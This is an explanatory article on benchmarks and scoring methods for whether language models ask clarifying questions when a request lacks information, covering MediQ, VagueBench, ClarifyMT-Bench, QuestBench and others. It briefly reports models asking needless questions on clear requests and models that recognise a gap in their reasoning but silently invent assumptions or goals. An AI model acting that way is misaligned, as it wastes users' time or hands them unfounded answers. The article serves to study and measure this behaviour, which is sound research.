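A model can answer some medical exam questions by guessing the missing information. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns two sets of these questions into consultations. The model sees the patient's age, gender and main complaint, and a simulated patient holds the rest of the record. In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble falling asleep, a poor appetite and tiredness, and the model has to choose between four drugs. The rest of the record mentions hopelessness, poor concentration and weight loss, which point towards depression. But a model trained on a lot of medical text may suspect depression from the complaint and the list of drugs alone.

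*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang and colleagues) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model answers roughly 60–70% of *MediQ* cases correctly from the initial information alone. Picking one of four drugs at random would be right 25% of the time. Suppose (with invented figures) that a model gets 65% right from the initial information and 90% with the full record. Then even perfect questions can add only 25 points, and a model that never asks anything looks fairly good.

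When Li, Balachandran and colleagues prompted models from 2024 to ask questions, accuracy was 11.3% lower than when the models answered immediately from the same initial information. In a test that reported only final accuracy, asking would therefore have looked worse than guessing.

A test builder can measure how much the removed information matters by running the test without any conversation at three levels of information, as *MediQ* does. The model gets the full record, only the initial information, or only the question and its answer options. The score at the last level shows how well the model can answer without any of the record, and the difference between the scores at the first two levels is the most that asking good questions could add.

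Hiding more of the record only partly prevents correct guesses. *MedClarify* (2026), which tests a system that asks diagnostic follow-up questions, hid every feature it could mask in 129 *MediQ* cases. Accuracy without any questions was still 26.0%, about half the 50.4% reached on the complete cases.

Huang and colleagues deal with guessing differently, by using the same starting information for several hidden answers. If a model is told only that an animal can swim, the animal could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and the test includes one round for each. A model that always answers "dolphin" is right in one round out of four.

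The same method would work for the discount-rate question. One simulated user wants 2018, another wants 2019, and both write "What was the discount rate?" A model that always uses the latest column scores 50%, and a model that asks can score 100%. Unlike Poelitz and McKenna's filter, this method doesn't require a separate test set for each student. But it is less realistic, because real users who leave out the year may nearly all want the latest one.

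### Shortened requests that are still complete

Sometimes a request is still complete after a detail is removed. In *LHAW*'s example, a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request to find all users. An agent that lists everyone has made no mistake, but its answer is wrong according to the original answer key, and a test of whether agents ask for missing information would count its not asking as a failure.

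A question is most likely to remain answerable when the detail removed only narrowed the request. For example, "What was the revenue from Europe in 2019?" is still a complete question without "from Europe", but without "in 2019" there is no longer a single answer in the table.

The judge model that looks for new tasks reads the shortened request and the agents' final replies, then decides whether all the attempts reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the request as written. This catches the list of users, but it can miss requests that allow many good answers. If three agents choose three different colours for "an appropriate color", their answers differ, so the request stays in the test as outcome-critical. A person who sees only the shortened request could catch this by saying whether they would need to ask anything before starting.

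### Few facts and undetermined answers

Removing facts one by one until the answer is no longer certain produces a graded test in which cases with many facts mostly have a settled answer and cases with few facts mostly don't. A model could do well on this test by judging how much information it has, without working out whether the missing part could change the answer.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, separated the two with medical scoring systems. One of these, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. If some facts are missing, one can calculate the lowest and highest totals that are still possible, *S*<sub>min</sub> and *S*<sub>max</sub>. With a threshold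 of *θ*, the missing facts cannot change the verdict if

$$S_{\min} \geq \theta \quad \text{or} \quad S_{\max} < \theta$$

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so two facts are enough to determine the verdict. For a patient with high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes, three facts are known, but the verdict is still open because age and earlier strokes are missing and the total could be anything from 1 to 4.

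The study used 15 scoring systems and 120 pairs of patients, with one settled and one open case in each pair. Both cases lacked the same number of facts and were about equally long. The model had to say which case contained enough information. The researchers then added one relevant fact to one of the cases without changing whether it was settled. For example, adding that the patient with high blood pressure is 68 leaves totals of 1 and 3 possible, so the case stays open. For comparison, they added irrelevant text of the same length, such as a relative's osteoarthritis. Longer additions brought the total to 1,080 pairs.

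The table gives the percentage of wrong choices with each model's reasoning at the highest level tested.

| Model | No addition | Relevant fact added to settled case | Relevant fact added to open case | Irrelevant text added to settled case | Irrelevant text added to open case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 23.3 | 14.2 | 13.3 |
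| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.0 | 5.0 | 24.2 | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20.0 | 10.8 | 29.2 | 23.3 | 19.2 |

Every model called open cases settled more often when one more relevant fact was added. For GPT-5.5, wrong choices rose from 2 to 6 out of 120, which is too few to be sure of the effect. Without reasoning, the same model's error rate rose from 34.2% to 52.5%, slightly worse than chance. Irrelevant text made models without reasoning less likely to call a case settled, so longer text alone doesn't explain the effect of the relevant fact. Reasoning removed most of the effect of irrelevant text but not that of the relevant fact.

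The prompt named each scoring system without listing its rules, so some errors may come from models recalling them incorrectly. That would not explain why errors rose or fell depending on which case received the extra fact. It is less clear how much this effect matters in conversation, because the models compared two cases side by side and never had to decide whether to ask a question.

A test of whether models ask for missing information should therefore include some items that can be answered from a few facts and some that can't be answered even with many. Such items are easy to make from tables. If a table gives a discount rate of 2.9% for 2018 and leaves the 2019 cell empty, a model can still tell that the rate was above 2.5% in at least one of those years, so it doesn't need to ask for the 2019 figure.

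### Controls with gaps of their own

The complete versions can be faulty too. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, looked for underspecified questions in four standard collections that testers normally treat as complete. The question in their title comes from one of these, Natural Questions, where the listed answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which is reasonable if "the championship" means the second tier of English football.

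They used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which classified 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA as underspecified, and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions. Some lacked a necessary part, such as the country in "what's the capital?" Others had an unclear reference, an unclear level of detail, or an unstated standard for words like "best" or "richest".

These percentages are rough because the classifier agreed with an expert's labels on only 77% of a checked sample. If it wrongly flagged 23% of clear questions, a collection with no underspecified questions would appear to be 23% underspecified, which is more than the figure for TriviaQA. It also flagged a question about which disease killed a composer's father because the cause of death is disputed, although the question itself isn't missing any information.

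Rewriting the flagged questions to make them complete improved the answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's score for word overlap with the answer key rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 38.8% to 50.0%. But the models that rewrote the questions had seen the correct answers, so their versions may contain hints. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle found little overlap in wording between the new questions and the answers, but a hint doesn't have to repeat the answer's words. They treat the gains as an upper bound.

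Faulty controls lower the measured asking precision of good models. Suppose a test has 100 versions with information withheld and 100 complete controls, but 16 of the controls are in fact underspecified. A model that asks exactly when it should would ask 116 times, and its precision would be 100/116, or 0.86, instead of 1. With 53 faulty controls, it would be 0.65.

Poelitz and McKenna's first step removes only some of these controls, because a student may have happened to pick the reading that the answer key expects. A builder could also run each complete version several times and inspect any that get different answers. In tests with tables, the share of faulty controls is probably lower than these percentages, because the classifier was given each question without any accompanying text, and a table often supplies what a question leaves out.

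### Whether vague or missing details do more harm

Studies disagree about whether vague details hurt an agent more than missing ones. When *LHAW* applied its three operations to tasks from TheAgentCompany, the agent, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 29.6% of requests after deletion, 27.5% after generic replacement and 19.2% after vague replacement. Vague replacement also produced the most outcome-critical requests, 173 compared with 146 for deletion. The proposed explanation is that a phrase such as "the file" leads an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while a missing detail is easier to notice. This is plausible, but the comparison measured only success, not whether the agent noticed the problem.

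*AM-Bench* found the opposite. Its 20,160 runs cover five models, each with four kinds of agent software. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with a complete request. The table gives the success rates for the other versions of the request, along with estimates of what they would have been if someone had answered the agents' questions. The estimates replace the result of every run in which the agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete request.

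| Unclear part | Ambiguous | Missing | Ambiguous, questions answered | Missing, questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 36.6 |
| Context | 27.8 | 19.4 | 34.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint | 33.7 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 3.2 |

The result for goals seems to come mostly from the lack of replies. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed. Agents asked in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal but in 13.2% of runs with an ambiguous one. In the estimate that assumes agents get answers, missing goals do less harm than ambiguous ones, which fits the idea that agents notice missing goals more easily.

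The zero for missing constraints has a different cause. The checker still enforces the rules that were removed from the request, so an agent can finish the job and fail for breaking a rule it never saw. In one scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent from opening certain protected files. The version with the missing constraint drops this rule and also tells the agent to use any validation material that seems useful, which encourages the agent to open them. The ambiguous version still forbids the agent from retrieving clearly secret material.

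Neither explanation accounts for the result on context, where missing details remain about five points worse than ambiguous ones even in the estimate with answers. The two studies may have removed different amounts of information. *LHAW* takes only one or two phrases out of a detailed request. In the sales task from *AM-Bench*, the version with missing context loses the guidance about sources, the name of the server and the instructions for submitting the result. The ambiguous version keeps most of this in vaguer wording, which can mislead an agent but also gives it more to guess from.

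The evidence from *LHAW* is narrower, covering one model and 13 tasks. To settle the question, a study would have to delete phrases in one version of each task, replace the same phrases with vague ones in another, and test several models on both. It would also have to include a user who answers questions, so that the agent could find out a hidden rule by asking.

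## Scoring the decision to ask

Before scoring whether a model asks, a tester has to decide whether and how to tell the model it can ask. The prompt can contain only the task, or it can also give the model permission to ask. The tester can also offer a chance to ask in a separate follow-up message, or provide a tool that sends the user a question and returns the reply. This choice can determine the result, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B in Poelitz and McKenna's test.

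A prompt with only the task is closest to how people use a chat assistant, since few of them add "ask me if anything is missing". Giving an agent a tool for asking is just as realistic, because an agent in the middle of a long job needs some way to reach the user. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and succeeded in 3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and succeeded in 11%. The comparison is rough because each model had about 100 sessions, but GPT-5.2's results show that an agent can ask often and still fail.

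Tests also differ in how strongly they encourage the model to ask. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, wrote two optional additions to a request. The weak one invites the model to ask if it needs more information. The strong one tells it that the query is probably incomplete and that it must ask before answering. A model that asks after the strong version may be doing so only because it was told to. Some tests require a fixed number of questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), which covers requests for images, when trained assistants were free to choose, they asked questions in most conversations but stopped before reaching the fixed number.

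### Maths problems with a missing premise or goal

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, tested five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They gave the models incomplete maths problems, either alone or with explicit permission to ask for missing information. To create these problems, a language model split problems from two maths collections into a goal, premises and background, removed either the goal or one premise, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary problem. In one original problem, a bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute and the task is to convert that speed to inches per second. The version without the premise says only that the bicycle "is traveling", but the task is still to find its speed. The version without the goal gives the speed but contains no question.

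This produced 1,311 incomplete test problems, and the original problems served as controls. The prompt that gave permission to ask told the model to begin its reply with "Clarification Question" if it needed information. The table gives the percentage of problems from MATH 500, the easier collection, on which each model asked for information.

| Model | Premise missing, task only | Premise missing, permission | Complete, task only | Complete, permission |
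|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.1 | 48.7 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 Plus | 21.6 | 51.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 27.4 | 50.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Grok 3 mini | 34.2 | 55.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 33.7 | 53.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

With permission to ask, the models asked about only half of the problems that nobody could solve. The rates were similar on the harder collection and varied more when the goal was missing, from 35% to 58%. Permission still made the models ask more often, and it led to few needless questions, on at most 2.5% of complete problems here and 8.3% in the harder collection. Part of the increase may come from the scoring. With permission, Huang and colleagues counted any reply containing the word "clarification" as asking, while for the bare task they used a judge model to check whether the reply asked anything.

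The reasoning was readable for only two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Plus. When a premise was missing and these models did not ask for it, they tried to work around the gap in 74–81% of cases, for example by assuming a value. In 19–28% of cases, they recognised in their reasoning that they should ask but answered anyway. When given permission to ask, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about twice as much reasoning before a guess as it did on a complete problem, but only 0.6 times as much when it asked.

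When the goal was missing, the models' reasoning contained an invented goal in about 95% or more of the failures, and recognition of the need to ask in at most 5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models notice gaps but tend to solve something instead of asking. That explanation fits the failures with missing premises better than those with missing goals. However, a judge model read only the first ten steps of long reasoning, so it may have missed cases where the model noticed the gap later.

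### Scores that constant asking cannot win

The maths study also gives each model an overall score, the share of problems on which it made the right choice between asking and answering. When given permission to ask, the five models scored between 59% and 67%. But the published figures imply that about 72% of the problems were incomplete, so a program that asked about every problem would have outscored all five.

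The simplest remedy is to print the asking rates on withheld and complete versions side by side, because a constant asker then shows 100% in both columns. *Balanced accuracy* turns the two rates into one number:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{asking rate on withheld versions} + (1 - \text{asking rate on complete versions})}{2}$$

A model that always asks, never asks, or asks at random scores 50%, whatever the mix of tasks. On the problems in the table above, Grok 3 mini scores 67% when given only the task and 78% when also given permission to ask.

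Recent models rarely ask about vague everyday requests unless the prompt encourages it. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces VagueBench, a benchmark built from 250 complete requests by users of a commercial assistant, with two vaguer versions of each. For example, one request is to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The first vaguer version leaves out the word "summarize", and the second is just "Help me work on this article". On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. Even if GPT-5.4 never asked about a complete request, its balanced accuracy would be only about 55%. All three models had already been superseded when the study appeared in November 2026.

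Answering without asking is sometimes justified. A model that gets an article and a request for five bullet points on its economic implications can reasonably guess that the user wants a summary. Answering "Help me work on this article" without first asking what kind of help the user wants is much harder to defend.

Balanced accuracy treats both errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. A cost-weighted score lets the tester set the price of each. Suppose a share *p* of requests lacks something, the model asks on a share *R* of those and a share *F* of the complete ones, each question costs the user *c*, and each wrong guess costs *L*. If every question fills the gap and every unasked gap leads to a wrong answer, the average cost per request is

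$$c\,[\,pR + (1-p)F\,] + L\,p\,(1-R)$$

The next table applies this to Qwen3.5-27B on the vaguest VagueBench requests, using invented figures of 1 minute lost for a question and 10 minutes lost for a wrong guess. It compares the model as released, the same model with a prompt that encourages questions, and the model after Zhang and colleagues trained it to ask. The last two columns assume that 5% and 50% of requests are vague, respectively.

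| Model | Asks on vague (%) | Asks on complete (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Minutes, 5% vague | Minutes, 50% vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 2.0 | 1.6 | 50.2 | 0.51 | 4.92 |
| Encouraging prompt | 47.2 | 42.8 | 52.2 | 0.69 | 3.09 |
| Trained | 91.2 | 5.2 | 93.0 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Always asks | 100 | 100 | 50.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Zhang and colleagues take the jump from 2% to 47% as confirmation that the model already had the ability to ask and was suppressing it. But the prompted model asked about complete requests nearly as often as vague ones, which suggests that the prompt made it more likely to ask without making it noticeably better at telling when it should. If only 5% of requests are vague, users would be better off with a model that never asks.

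In the maths study, by contrast, giving models permission to ask made them ask more often almost only on the incomplete problems. The tasks may explain the difference. A maths problem with a missing premise has no definite answer, whereas nearly any everyday request would benefit from more detail, so a model encouraged to ask can always find something to ask about.

A model that always asks can still score better than the trained model when questions take little time to answer. If a question took half a minute and half of all requests were vague, the user would lose 0.50 minutes per request with the model that always asks and 0.68 with the trained model. The score is right to favor constant asking here, because the user would be better off answering a question every time.

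### Asking too little and too much

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested ten models and found both errors, often in the same model. They started with 1,020 ambiguous requests, each followed by a clarifying question. Six types of simulated user then replied to each question, which gave 6,120 conversations. One type supplies the missing details precisely and another refuses to, for example by saying that anything is fine. The model should answer both. The other four types give vague, off-topic, contradictory or false replies, and the model should ask again. The researchers prompted each model to choose between asking and answering, and to start its reply with words that show its choice.

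The table gives the percentage of correct choices after the user's reply for five of the models. The reported average weights all six types of user equally, and balanced accuracy gives equal weight to replies that call for an answer and replies that call for a question.

| Model | Reported average | Should answer | Should ask again | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.1 | 54.7 | 88.4 | 71.5 |
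| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.8 | 36.2 | 94.1 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 74.7 | 76.8 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| o3 | 64.2 | 56.2 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9 | 84.8 | 44.5 | 64.6 |
| Always asks | 66.7 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |

Four of the six types call for a question, so a model that always asks would average 66.7%, more than o3 or Qwen2.5 7B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks second of the ten models on the reported average but sixth on balanced accuracy, because it asked again after 63% of the precise replies. Qwen2.5 7B made the opposite mistake and answered after 64% of the vague replies.

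Luo and colleagues emphasise that models ask too little and that their accuracy drops as a conversation goes on. The drop may be partly due to how turns are scored. For all ten models, the reported second-turn accuracy is within a percentage point of the first-turn accuracy multiplied by the average in the table above. For o3, 0.718 × 0.642 = 0.461, which matches the reported figure. This suggests that a later turn counts as correct only if the earlier ones were correct too. If so, scores would fall with each turn even for a model that performed equally well throughout.

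Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, AskBench, also measures what happens after a model decides whether to ask. Its AskMind half has 400 questions from collections covering maths, medicine, science and general reasoning. A language model removed or blurred details in each question and wrote a checklist of what was missing. The tested model gets three turns and must answer on the last. A judge model plays the user, reveals only what the tested model asks for, and marks the answer. The other half, AskOverconfidence, adds false claims to questions instead of removing details.

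On AskMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of the questions correctly but obtained every checklist item before answering in only 12.4% of cases. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 49.5% and 11.8%. Both models must have answered many questions correctly with items still missing, either because they guessed well or because the items did not matter. An audit of 50 AskMind questions found that some of the removed details were not decisive.

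AskMind has no complete versions of its requests, and it penalizes needless questions only after the model has obtained every missing item. It therefore can't measure how often a model would ask needless questions when the user's request was clear from the start.

### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theory gives a rule for a single question: ask if the expected gain from the answer is greater than the cost of asking. Let *U* be how well things turn out, *a* an action the model could take, *y* a reply the user might give and *c* the cost of the question. The model should ask if

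$$\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, y]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a] > c$$

The first term is the expected result if the model gets the reply and then chooses its best action. The second is the expected result of its best action without asking.

Suppose 70% of users who ask "What was the discount rate?" mean the rate for 2019 and the rest mean 2018. The best guess is 2019, which is wrong 30% of the time. If a wrong figure wastes 10 minutes of the user's time, guessing wastes 3 minutes on average. Asking would avoid that loss, so the model should ask when the user is at the screen and can reply in half a minute.

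If the user has gone into a meeting and the work would stop for an hour until they reply, asking would take 60 minutes to save an average of 3, so the model should go ahead with 2019. But if the figure is going into published accounts, where an error would take five hours to fix, guessing would waste 90 minutes on average, so the model should ask and wait. The model should ask whenever the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds *c*/*L*. That threshold is 5% for the user at the screen and 20% for the published accounts. In the meeting case with the smaller loss, no level of doubt would justify asking.

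A question can be informative and still have no value by this rule. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but would not help the agent choose, while asking about an arrival deadline could. Similarly, suppose a model has to say how a fair coin landed. Learning which of eight equally likely numbers someone picked gives it three bits of information but leaves its chance of winning at 50%. Learning how the coin landed gives it only one bit but raises that chance to 100%.

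The rule also assumes that the model makes the best use of the reply, and a model that ignores the reply gains nothing from asking. Huang and colleagues therefore define the value of a question relative to the model that will receive the answer:

$$g = Q - V$$

Here *Q* is the model's average result if it first asks the question and gets a reply, and *V* is its average result if it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something itself. A tester can estimate both by running the model several times from the same point in a conversation, with and without the question. The tester could also use this comparison to check which withheld versions a particular model should ask about.

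### Ask first, state an assumption or cover every reading

Instead of guessing silently, a model can ask a question, state its assumption and answer, or answer for every reading of the request. People disagree about which of these a test should reward. Asking first avoids wasted work but delays every user, including those whose request the model had understood. Stating an assumption delays nobody, but the user has to read it and spot the mistake. Answering for every reading avoids both problems when there are few readings.

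In the discount-rate example, if the model replies "Assuming you mean 2019, the rate was 2.1%", a user who meant 2018 can correct it at once and lose perhaps one minute instead of ten. The expected loss is then 0.3 minutes, less than the half minute a question would take. Giving the rates for both years would take only the few seconds needed to read the second figure. But if the model is about to delete files or send an email, the user may read the stated assumption too late to stop it.

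Several tests do not allow this comparison. Zhang and colleagues classify a model's first reply as either a question or an answer, and ClarifyMT-Bench makes the model choose between the two. Both give a model that states its assumption the same mark for its decision as a model that guesses silently. It would be fairer to record stated assumptions and multiple answers separately, each with its own penalty.

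OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave, and its advice has shifted towards stating assumptions. The first edition included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the blogger thezvi (*On OpenAI's Model Spec*). By a later edition, this had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (thezvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) also tells models to consider which of their actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants. It gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

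In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of the detailed style guidance, so the older wording may no longer apply.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good judgment over strict rules. Anthropic thinks clear rules make most sense in certain cases, such as when errors would be so severe that predictability is critical. For clarifying questions, this would support a firm rule about asking before an irreversible step but let the model judge whether to ask about a discount rate. Neither company's wording specifies how much doubt makes a question "appropriate", so the tester still has to choose the scoring penalties.

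### What training changes

It is easy to train a model to ask more questions, but harder to train it to ask only when it should. The result depends on what the training rewards.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on incomplete questions. The model earned 0.8 points for asking about some of the missing items and 1 point for asking about all of them, and it lost 2 points for answering before the last turn. On AskMind, its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%, and the share of questions on which it obtained every missing item rose from 21% to 68%. These results call for caution because the same judge model supplied the rewards and graded the test. A related model, trained on false claims, scored 99% on the medical exam questions in their original form. That is hard to believe of a 7-billion-parameter model, given that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. However, a different judge still ranked the trained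 model well above the untrained one on AskMind.

Zhao and colleagues checked for side effects on IN3, a collection of vague and clear instructions for agents. The model now asked about 94% of the vague instructions, up from 65%, but it answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. Its balanced accuracy fell from 82% to 78%. The percentages fit a sample of 17 vague and 8 clear instructions, so the drop on clear ones amounts to three tasks. The drop is still to be expected, because training that penalizes every early answer doesn't teach the model when an early answer is right.

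In the maths study, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on complete problems paired with correct solutions and incomplete problems paired with clarifying questions. On the MATH 500 problems, the trained model asked for clarification on 78% of those with a missing premise and 4% of the complete ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87%. But it solved only 73% of the complete problems, compared with 98% for the official reasoning model built on the same base. Adding written reasoning to the training examples raised the share of complete problems solved to 81%, but the model then asked for clarification on only 57% of the problems with a missing premise.

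The trained model from VagueBench kept needless questions to 5%, but its training requests came from the same source as the test requests and had details removed in the same way. On AmbigQA, which it had not trained on, it asked about only 16% of the ambiguous questions. Its F1 there was 26%, and a second model with the same training reached 45%. A model that always asked would score at least 67%, because more than half of AmbigQA's questions are ambiguous.

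CLEAT, from October 2026, trains a model on the value of its questions. At selected points in a conversation, the training program runs the model with and without a particular question and compares the results. A small second network, the controller, learns to predict the difference, while the model learns which questions to ask and how to use the replies. Huang and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-4B and measured its judgment accuracy on IN3, the share of instructions, vague or clear, on which it correctly chose between asking and going ahead.

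Judgment accuracy rose from 65.7% to 84.0%, and the trained model asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the task outcome, left judgment accuracy almost unchanged at 66.1%. Some methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates but had quite different judgment accuracy. The difference must come from the clear instructions, where some methods asked needlessly more often than others.

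Judgment accuracy still depends on the mix of tasks. A model that always asks would match CLEAT on any collection in which 84% of the instructions are vague. CLEAT's controller also asks whenever it predicts any gain, and it applies a penalty for asking only if the benchmark sets one. Without one, it learns as though interruptions did not matter, so a model for busy users would need to require a larger predicted gain before asking.

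## Scoring what the model asks for and when it stops

To score what a model asks for, and not just whether it asks, a tester has to know which facts would settle the answer. In logic puzzles and maths problems, a program can work out which facts those are.

### Computing which facts are missing

The tester first writes the task as a *constraint satisfaction problem*, which has variables, the possible values of each, constraints that link the variables, the values already known, and a target variable whose value is the answer. In the question about Janet's eggs, the equation is the constraint, the one egg she ate is the known value, and the number she has left is the target.

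The program then considers every combination of values that fits the constraints and the known values. The task is underspecified if these combinations give different values for the target. If they all give the same value, the model has nothing to ask, even when the question leaves out a detail. For example, if a table listed only 2018 and 2019 and the discount rate was 2.1% in both years, "What was the discount rate?" would have a single answer without a year.

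A *sufficient set* is a set of unknown variables whose values would settle the target, whatever those values turned out to be. If Ω is the collection of possible combinations and *Y*(*ω*) is the value of the target in combination *ω*, then a set *S* is sufficient if

$$\omega_1 \text{ and } \omega_2 \text{ agree on every variable in } S \;\Rightarrow\; Y(\omega_1) = Y(\omega_2)$$

for every pair of combinations in Ω. A sufficient set is *minimal* if no smaller set is sufficient. Its size, *k*, is the number of facts that the model may have to ask for.

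In the guessing game about an animal that can swim, for example, the answer is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and the model can ask about gills, eggs and feathers.

| Animal | Has gills | Lays eggs | Has feathers | Fewest answers that identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | depends on the species | no | 1 |
| Dolphin | no | no | no | 2 |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| Turtle | no | yes | no | 3 |

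No two of these traits are sufficient. Gills and eggs don't separate the penguin from the turtle, gills and feathers don't separate the dolphin from the turtle, and eggs and feathers don't separate the turtle from a shark that lays eggs. All three are sufficient, so *k* = 3. But *k* describes the worst case, and a lucky model may need fewer answers. If it asks about gills first and the animal has them, the animal is the shark. Only the turtle takes all three answers. Huang and colleagues, whose example this is, say that the penguin does, but feathers alone identify the penguin.

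The value of *k* also depends on which questions the model is allowed to ask. If it could ask "Does it lay eggs on land?" and "Is it a bird or a mammal?", the two answers would separate all four animals, and *k* would be 2.

To build a test item, the tester hides *k* values from a complete problem. The program then checks that the facts determine the target when all *k* values are restored, but not when any are missing. This proves that the hidden values matter, whereas *LHAW* had to infer it from a few trial runs.

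### One missing fact

QuestBench, which Li and colleagues released in March 2025, covers the simplest case, in which learning one missing fact is enough to settle the answer. The model gets a problem and a list of possible questions, including "No questions needed", and has to choose a correct one. QuestBench has four types of task. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when the prompt contained no worked examples and did not tell the model to reason step by step.

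| Task type | What the model has to work out | o1-preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-Q | Whether a person called Alice has a certain trait, given rules such as "jittery and strange people are stubborn" | 49.9 | 37.4 | 30.1 | 27.4 |
| Planning-Q | The shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks when their starting positions are only partly known | 42.3 | 47.3 | 7.5 | 24.5 |
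| GSM-Q | The answer to a grade-school maths problem in words | 91.3 | 84.7 | 91.3 | 86.8 |
| GSME-Q | The answer to the same kind of problem in equations | 98.0 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 96.7 |

The best models of that time chose a correct question in 40–50% of the logic and planning tasks and in over 90% of the maths tasks. The maths tasks were much smaller, with 3.5 variables on average, compared with 38 in the logic tasks and 46 in the planning tasks. None of the tasks is hard for a conventional program. A search that worked backwards from the target for up to ten steps found a correct question in 99.8% of the logic tasks and 93.9% of the planning tasks.

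Li and colleagues also tested whether the models chose badly because they couldn't solve the problems. They restored the missing fact, asked the models to solve the complete versions, and looked only at the problems each model had solved. In planning, GPT-4o's share of correct questions rose from 24% to 33% and Gemini's from 47% to 54%, but in logic the share barely changed. They concluded that being able to solve a problem may be necessary for asking the right question but isn't enough.

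The planning result supports this conclusion better than the logic result does. A logic problem has a true-or-false answer and can have several complete versions. It counted as solved if the model got any one version right, so random guessing would often pass. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, "solved" 1,101 of the 1,150 logic problems but almost never chose a correct question. The filter removed so few logic problems that accuracy could hardly have changed.

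The models were also poor at noticing that a planning problem was incomplete. In a set where 42% of the problems lacked a fact, Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o answered "not sure" at most 5% of the time. The ability to notice a gap was only weakly correlated with the ability to identify the missing fact, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.29 across the four task types.

### Several missing facts

MT-InfoSeek, which Huang and colleagues at Harvard and Google DeepMind released in August 2026, extends QuestBench to problems in which several facts are missing at once. It has 5,251 problems from logic, maths, biology, medicine and general knowledge. These problems yield 9,006 tasks, because the same starting information can come with different hidden answers. The tester knows *k* in every part except general knowledge, which is a game of 20 Questions. The value of *k* ranges from 1 to 4, or from 1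 to 3 in logic.

In one of the maths problems on Huang and colleagues' project page, each chicken eats three cups of feed a day over three meals, and the model must find the size of the flock's last meal. With *C* chickens and meals of *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ cups, *F*₃ = 3*C* − *F*₁ − *F*₂. The problem gives *F*₂ = 25, so the model has to ask for *C* and *F*₁. The problem also includes two irrelevant figures about the chickens' water.

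The test has three protocols. The model estimates *k* in the first and names a minimal sufficient set in the second, both from the problem alone. In the third, it asks for one fact per turn until it decides to answer. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which have since been superseded.

**Estimating *k*.** The models estimated *k* for a set of logic problems, all of them incomplete, by choosing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or "not sure". They chose 0, meaning that nothing was missing, for only 0.6% of the problems. This doesn't show that they can tell incomplete problems from complete ones, because a model that reported a gap in every problem would have done just as well.

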